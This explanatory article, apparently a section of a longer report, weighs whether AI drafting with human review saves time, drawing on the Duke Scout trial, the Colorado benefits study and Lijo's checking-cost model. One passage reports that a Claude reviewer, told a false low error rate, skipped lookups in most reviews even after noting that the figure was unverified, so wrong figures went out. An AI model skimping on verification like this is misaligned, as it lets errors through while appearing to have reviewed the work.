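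We can't use these counts to work out how often review fails, because nobody knows how many invented cases lawyers remove before filing. The rise may also reflect greater use of AI. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. The databases also mostly record errors that a judge or an opponent could confirm by looking up a citation, so a brief that cites only real cases but leaves out the controlling one would not normally appear in them.

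## Does grounded drafting with review hold up at work once checking time is counted?

Clinical staff at Duke University finished their work in over a third less time with a tool that cites its sources, even counting the time they spent checking, and blind graders found the work no worse. In Colorado, officials who edited AI drafts saved almost no time, and their work was about as good as when they wrote alone. The results may differ because of how long each job takes to do compared with how long it takes to check.

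Both trials compared AI help with no AI, so they test whether drafting with review is worthwhile, but not whether grounded drafts lead to better answers than ungrounded ones.

### Searching patient records at Duke

Scout, which Duke built for its own hospitals, answers questions about a patient's medical record. A language model plans a search, collects the relevant notes and test results, and writes an answer with a citation for each claim. Clicking a citation opens the original text.

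In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout with 20 doctors, nurses, transplant coordinators and other staff. Senior physicians in seven specialties each designed a form like those their teams fill in from patient records, and chose ten patients. The cancer form, for instance, had fields for the tumour's type and stage and the dates of past treatments.

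Each participant completed ten forms, five with Scout and five with the record alone, for a total of 200 forms. The researchers randomized which method came first. This crossover design compares each person's results under both methods, so a naturally fast worker can't make one method look better.

They timed themselves, including the time spent writing their request, waiting for Scout and checking its answer. They were told to stop the clock only when they would be comfortable handing in the form. The senior physicians then scored the forms from 0 to 10 without knowing who had used Scout.

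| | Record alone | With Scout | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes | 37.6% less (31.1% to 43.5%) |
| Accuracy | 8.08 | 8.28 | +0.20 (−0.20 to +0.61) |
| Completeness | 7.39 | 8.23 | +0.84 (+0.44 to +1.24) |
| Relevance | 8.50 | 8.55 | +0.05 (−0.33 to +0.43) |

The saving is slightly larger than the law students' best result with Vincent AI. The figure may be too high for clinicians who already know their patients, whom the researchers excluded. Gao and colleagues think it may be too low for longer jobs, which would otherwise require more searching.

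The gain in completeness is encouraging because reviewers find omissions hard to notice. But the forms listed everything the answer had to include, so a missing item left a visible gap. The Georgia adviser has no such form, so if a draft omits the standard deduction, she may not realize that one exists.

An ungrounded model has no information about a particular patient, so it would be useless for this work. To isolate the effect of the citations, researchers would have to hide them from half of Scout's users.

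### What "no worse" means

Before the trial, the researchers decided to call the work no worse if the whole confidence interval, the range of average differences that fits the data, lay above −0.5 points. All three intervals met this criterion.

On the accuracy scale, an 8 means no clinically significant errors, while a 7 allows one error of moderate importance, such as the wrong class of drug. The physicians who graded the forms agreed that an average loss smaller than the half-point margin would be too small to notice in practice.

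A small average loss in accuracy can still include a few very bad forms. The results don't rule out a loss of 0.2 points, which could mean that every form got slightly worse, or that one form in 25 fell by five points and the rest stayed the same. A form that fell from 8 to 3 would get the grade for misleading work that could cause harm if nobody checked the record.

The researchers also checked all 187 claims in five of Scout's unedited answers. They found six that the record didn't properly support, though two were true and only lacked the right citation. The main problems were outdated notes that newer ones contradicted, and symptoms listed in the wrong category.

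Four wrong claims in 187 is an error rate of about 2%, but these answers averaged 37 claims each. If each claim had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about half of such answers would contain an error. The true share is probably lower, because an automated checker had flagged far more problems in these five answers than in the average one. Still, a low error rate per claim doesn't mean a reviewer can safely skip checking a long draft.

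Participants found the work much less demanding with Scout, but thought they had done it slightly worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel less sure of information they haven't found themselves. A little doubt may be useful if it leads people to check that information.

### Editing without saving time in Colorado

When someone in Colorado claims unemployment benefits after leaving a job, an adjudicator may need to ask the worker or the employer for more details. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a tool that drafts these questions. The tool grounds its drafts in the claim file but doesn't retrieve rules or cite passages.

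Eight adjudicators produced 788 drafts for 200 past claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. Members of the state's quality assurance team then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing how each was produced. They judged the questions in the drafts, so the study doesn't show whether the tool led to more correct benefits decisions.

The adjudicators edited most of the model's drafts, used 22% unchanged and discarded about 1%. Their edits helped, since the quality team strongly preferred the edited drafts to the model's own. But the edited drafts were not clearly better than those adjudicators wrote without AI, and they took only four seconds less on average, a difference that could easily be chance. The tool also made questionnaires longer, with an average of 4.3 questions instead of 3.8.

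So review clearly improved the AI drafts, but the whole process still gained almost nothing. Adjudicators said the tool sped up simple claims, but on complicated ones they spent the time it saved on editing. Scout's users, by contrast, needed facts scattered across a long record, and a citation let them check in moments what might have taken minutes to find. The adjudicators already had the claim in front of them, and they had to understand it anyway before they could judge a question about it.

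All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, though only half thought it saved time. Comparing its output only with old files would also have made it look good. In 54% of comparisons, the quality team preferred the model's unedited questions to the ones the agency had originally sent, and in 31% it preferred the originals. But the questions adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial did even better against the originals, 56% to 26%. These adjudicators had no backlog to clear, and they knew that researchers were studying their work. An office that introduces AI and compares the results with last year's files could easily credit the tool with an improvement that came from extra attention.

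Magesh and colleagues expect the tool to help more when caseloads are high and staff are inexperienced. The two adjudicators who said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed produced better questions with it. But they are only two people, and a backlog might also leave less time for the edits that improved the drafts.

### When checking is worth the time

In an experiment on how to measure the time AI saves, *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) assumes that checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes and that an error that gets through takes 600 minutes to deal with later. With these figures, checking saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong (27/600). If 2% are wrong, sending drafts unchecked loses an average of 12 minutes per draft, which is less than the 27 minutes a check takes. If 10% are wrong, it loses an average of 60 minutes per draft, so checking saves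 time.

This assumes that the reviewer finds every error and never spoils a correct draft. With *p*, *c* and *h* again standing for the share of wrong drafts, the catch rate and the spoil rate, let *t* be the time a check takes and *L* the cost of a wrong answer. Ignoring the time it takes to make corrections, checking pays when:

*L* × (*pc* − (1 − *p*)*h*) > *t*

If a reviewer catches only half of the wrong drafts, checking is worth her time only when at least 9% of all drafts are wrong. If she also introduces errors into 1% of the correct drafts, the threshold rises to about 10.8%.

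Quick access to sources lowers the threshold. Lijo's drafts contain nine figures, and each takes three minutes to check. The other rows below use invented times:

| Time to check one figure | Time to check all nine | Checking pays if the share of wrong drafts is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 45 minutes | 7.5% |
| 3 minutes | 27 minutes | 4.5% |
| 1 minute | 9 minutes | 1.5% |
| 20 seconds | 3 minutes | 0.5% |

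Links that open at the right passage can make a draft worth checking even if it is accurate enough that, without them, sending it unread would make more sense. This applies mainly to errors in what the draft says, since links help less with finding what it leaves out.

A reviewer can also check only part of a draft. Lijo models this by assuming that the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*), where *k* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The first few minutes find the most errors, and an ideal reviewer stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of repair time on average. If *k* is 5 minutes, and an error takes 10 minutes to fix now or 600 later, she stops when the share of drafts that would go out with an error has fallen to 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

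That final error rate doesn't depend on how good the drafts were, as long as more than 0.85% of them were wrong. If grounding cut the share of wrong drafts from 20% to 10%, this reviewer would spend about 3.5 minutes less checking each draft and let through as many errors as before. If citations halved the time she needed to find an error, she would let through half as many. A trial that measured only the accuracy of final answers could therefore miss a benefit of better drafts, because the benefit may be that reviewers spend less time checking.

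Real reviewers are unlikely to behave as the model predicts. It assumes that they know how often drafts are wrong, and the Los Angeles caseworkers had almost no idea. The exact result also depends on the assumed search curve, and Lijo has not tested the model on people. But the model still gives a good reason to measure time and errors together.

Lijo does this for the consultants who had to pick a brand in the Boston Consulting Group experiment. Those with GPT-4 finished 6.8 minutes sooner on average, but gave wrong recommendations 13.9 percentage points more often. GPT-4 would save time overall only if a wrong recommendation took less than about 49 minutes to correct, which seems very unlikely for advice on which brand to invest in.

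Checking time also limits how much AI can speed up a job. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, an expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a draft of it. Even if every draft were perfect and appeared instantly, an expert who reviewed each one could work at most 3.7 times as fast. Lijo contrasts this limit with OpenAI's statement that models can do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, a figure that counts only the model's time.

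### Why a good record is a poor reason to stop

A reviewer who has seen only good drafts will naturally check less, and she would be right to if the error rate were below the break-even point. But it is hard for her to know when it is. If 20 drafts in a row are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% (at the 95% confidence level). By a rule of thumb that Lijo uses, she would need about 67 correct drafts in a row to show that fewer than 4.5% are wrong.

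Those 67 drafts count only if somebody checked them thoroughly. A draft that went out unread and drew no complaint may still have been wrong. The record also applies only to one kind of question, and a new model or an out-of-date manual could make it worthless.

In Lijo's model, trusting a tool too much does more harm than trusting it too little. One example is a reviewer who needs five minutes on average to find an error. If she thinks wrong drafts are ten times rarer than they are, she saves about 12 minutes of work per draft, but the extra errors leave her organisation 33.5 minutes worse off overall. If she thinks they are ten times more common than they are, she wastes about seven minutes. These figures apply when more than about 8.5% of drafts are wrong.

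Training may not solve the problem. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed AI suggestions made clinicians less accurate even though they had been trained to use AI.

### Tests on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these ideas on an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs that another Claude model had drafted, some with a wrong figure planted in them. The reviewer could look up each of the nine figures in company filings, and its instructions gave the times of 27 and 600 minutes.

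When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of its reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of its reviews, and at 10% or higher it always checked every line.

Lijo then told the reviewer model that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Adding a warning to treat the drafter's record as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3% was unverified but checked nothing.

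These results describe one model following costs written into its instructions, and they aren't evidence about people. The model corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, so its mistakes all came from not looking up those lines. The dermatologists who gave up correct answers, however, had looked at the sources.

An organisation that uses a model as a second reader should therefore be careful about what it tells that model about the drafts. A second reader can also add cost without any benefit. In another test, the same kind of AI reviewer checked every line of 20 drafts that turned out to have no errors. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the briefs itself, and the resulting briefs were no more accurate.

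### What happened over months of use

Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, report on a 14-week pilot of Nava's benefits chatbot, which cites its sources. The pilot included 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use fell over time and was higher at sites that handled many quick enquiries than at those that worked with the same clients for long periods.

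Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) reports that some caseworkers forgot about the chatbot because they needed it only once or twice a month. Others felt they already knew the answer or preferred to check official websites. Some wanted each answer to show when its source was last updated, which is sensible given how often rules change. Caseworkers also trusted the chatbot more than a general web search because every answer showed its sources. That trust is a reason to use the chatbot, but we can't infer from it how often they opened those sources.

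Surveys in the pilot gave some indication that caseworkers found learning the rules less of a strain with the chatbot, but too few people answered the final survey to establish that it made the work easier. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* attributes a 40% improvement in caseworkers' accuracy to the experiment and the pilot together, but the figure comes from the experiment alone. That experiment used prepared suggestions without citations, so the figure isn't evidence that the citing chatbot improved answers to real clients.

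Scout has a much longer record. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, followed 2,635 users through 80,465 tasks over 11 months. About 60% of users were active in the month after they first tried it, 48% in the third month and 46% in the sixth. The later figures come mostly from early volunteers, so they may not predict how many of the clinicians who gained access when Duke opened Scout to the whole health system in July 2026 will keep using it. Within a month of that opening, about a quarter of the 8,306 eligible people had taken the short required course and tried the tool.

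Steady use suggests that many people find Scout worth their time, but they may be misjudging that. In a small pilot of AI-written hospital discharge summaries, doctors saved only a modest amount of time compared with the effort they felt they had saved (Stanford University, 2026). Across five US hospitals and more than two years, doctors using AI to draft notes from their conversations with patients spent 16 minutes (10%) less a day on documentation, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*. The 37.6% saving at Duke covers one well-chosen kind of task, so the saving over a whole working day there would probably be smaller too.

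Long use also exposed faults that the short trial had not. In April 2026, clinicians testing Scout on discharge summaries found that it sometimes misread written descriptions of drug doses and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake. Duke's developers told Scout to copy doses word for word and stop calculating them. The next month they found that part of the search could fail midway, which might have left Scout to write an answer without evidence. They added a check for evidence immediately before Scout writes. Testing revealed both faults, and no wrong dose from the discharge summaries reached a patient's chart.

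### Rare errors, tired reviewers and lost skills

A trial the size of Duke's can reveal little about rare, serious errors. If one Scout-assisted answer in 1,000 contained a serious mistake that its user missed, the trial's 100 forms would have had about a 90% chance of containing none. Over 80,465 tasks, the same rate would mean about 80 such mistakes. Yeh and colleagues did not set out to measure accuracy or harm to patients during the rollout, so the number of tasks doesn't show how many went wrong.

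The trials also didn't test tired reviewers. Participants at Duke spent an average of about half an hour working with Scout, and they knew an expert would grade the result. The Colorado adjudicators handled ten claims a week for the study, without the pressure of a backlog. Someone reviewing her fortieth draft of the day may open fewer links and accept more of what she reads, but these studies can't show how many more errors she would miss.

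Over a longer period, clinicians who stop searching records themselves could become slower at it and worse at noticing a strange dose or a missing test. Researchers could detect this by repeating the Duke study after the same staff had used Scout for a year. If their scores on the five unaided forms had fallen, part of Scout's apparent advantage would exist because the staff had become worse at working without it.
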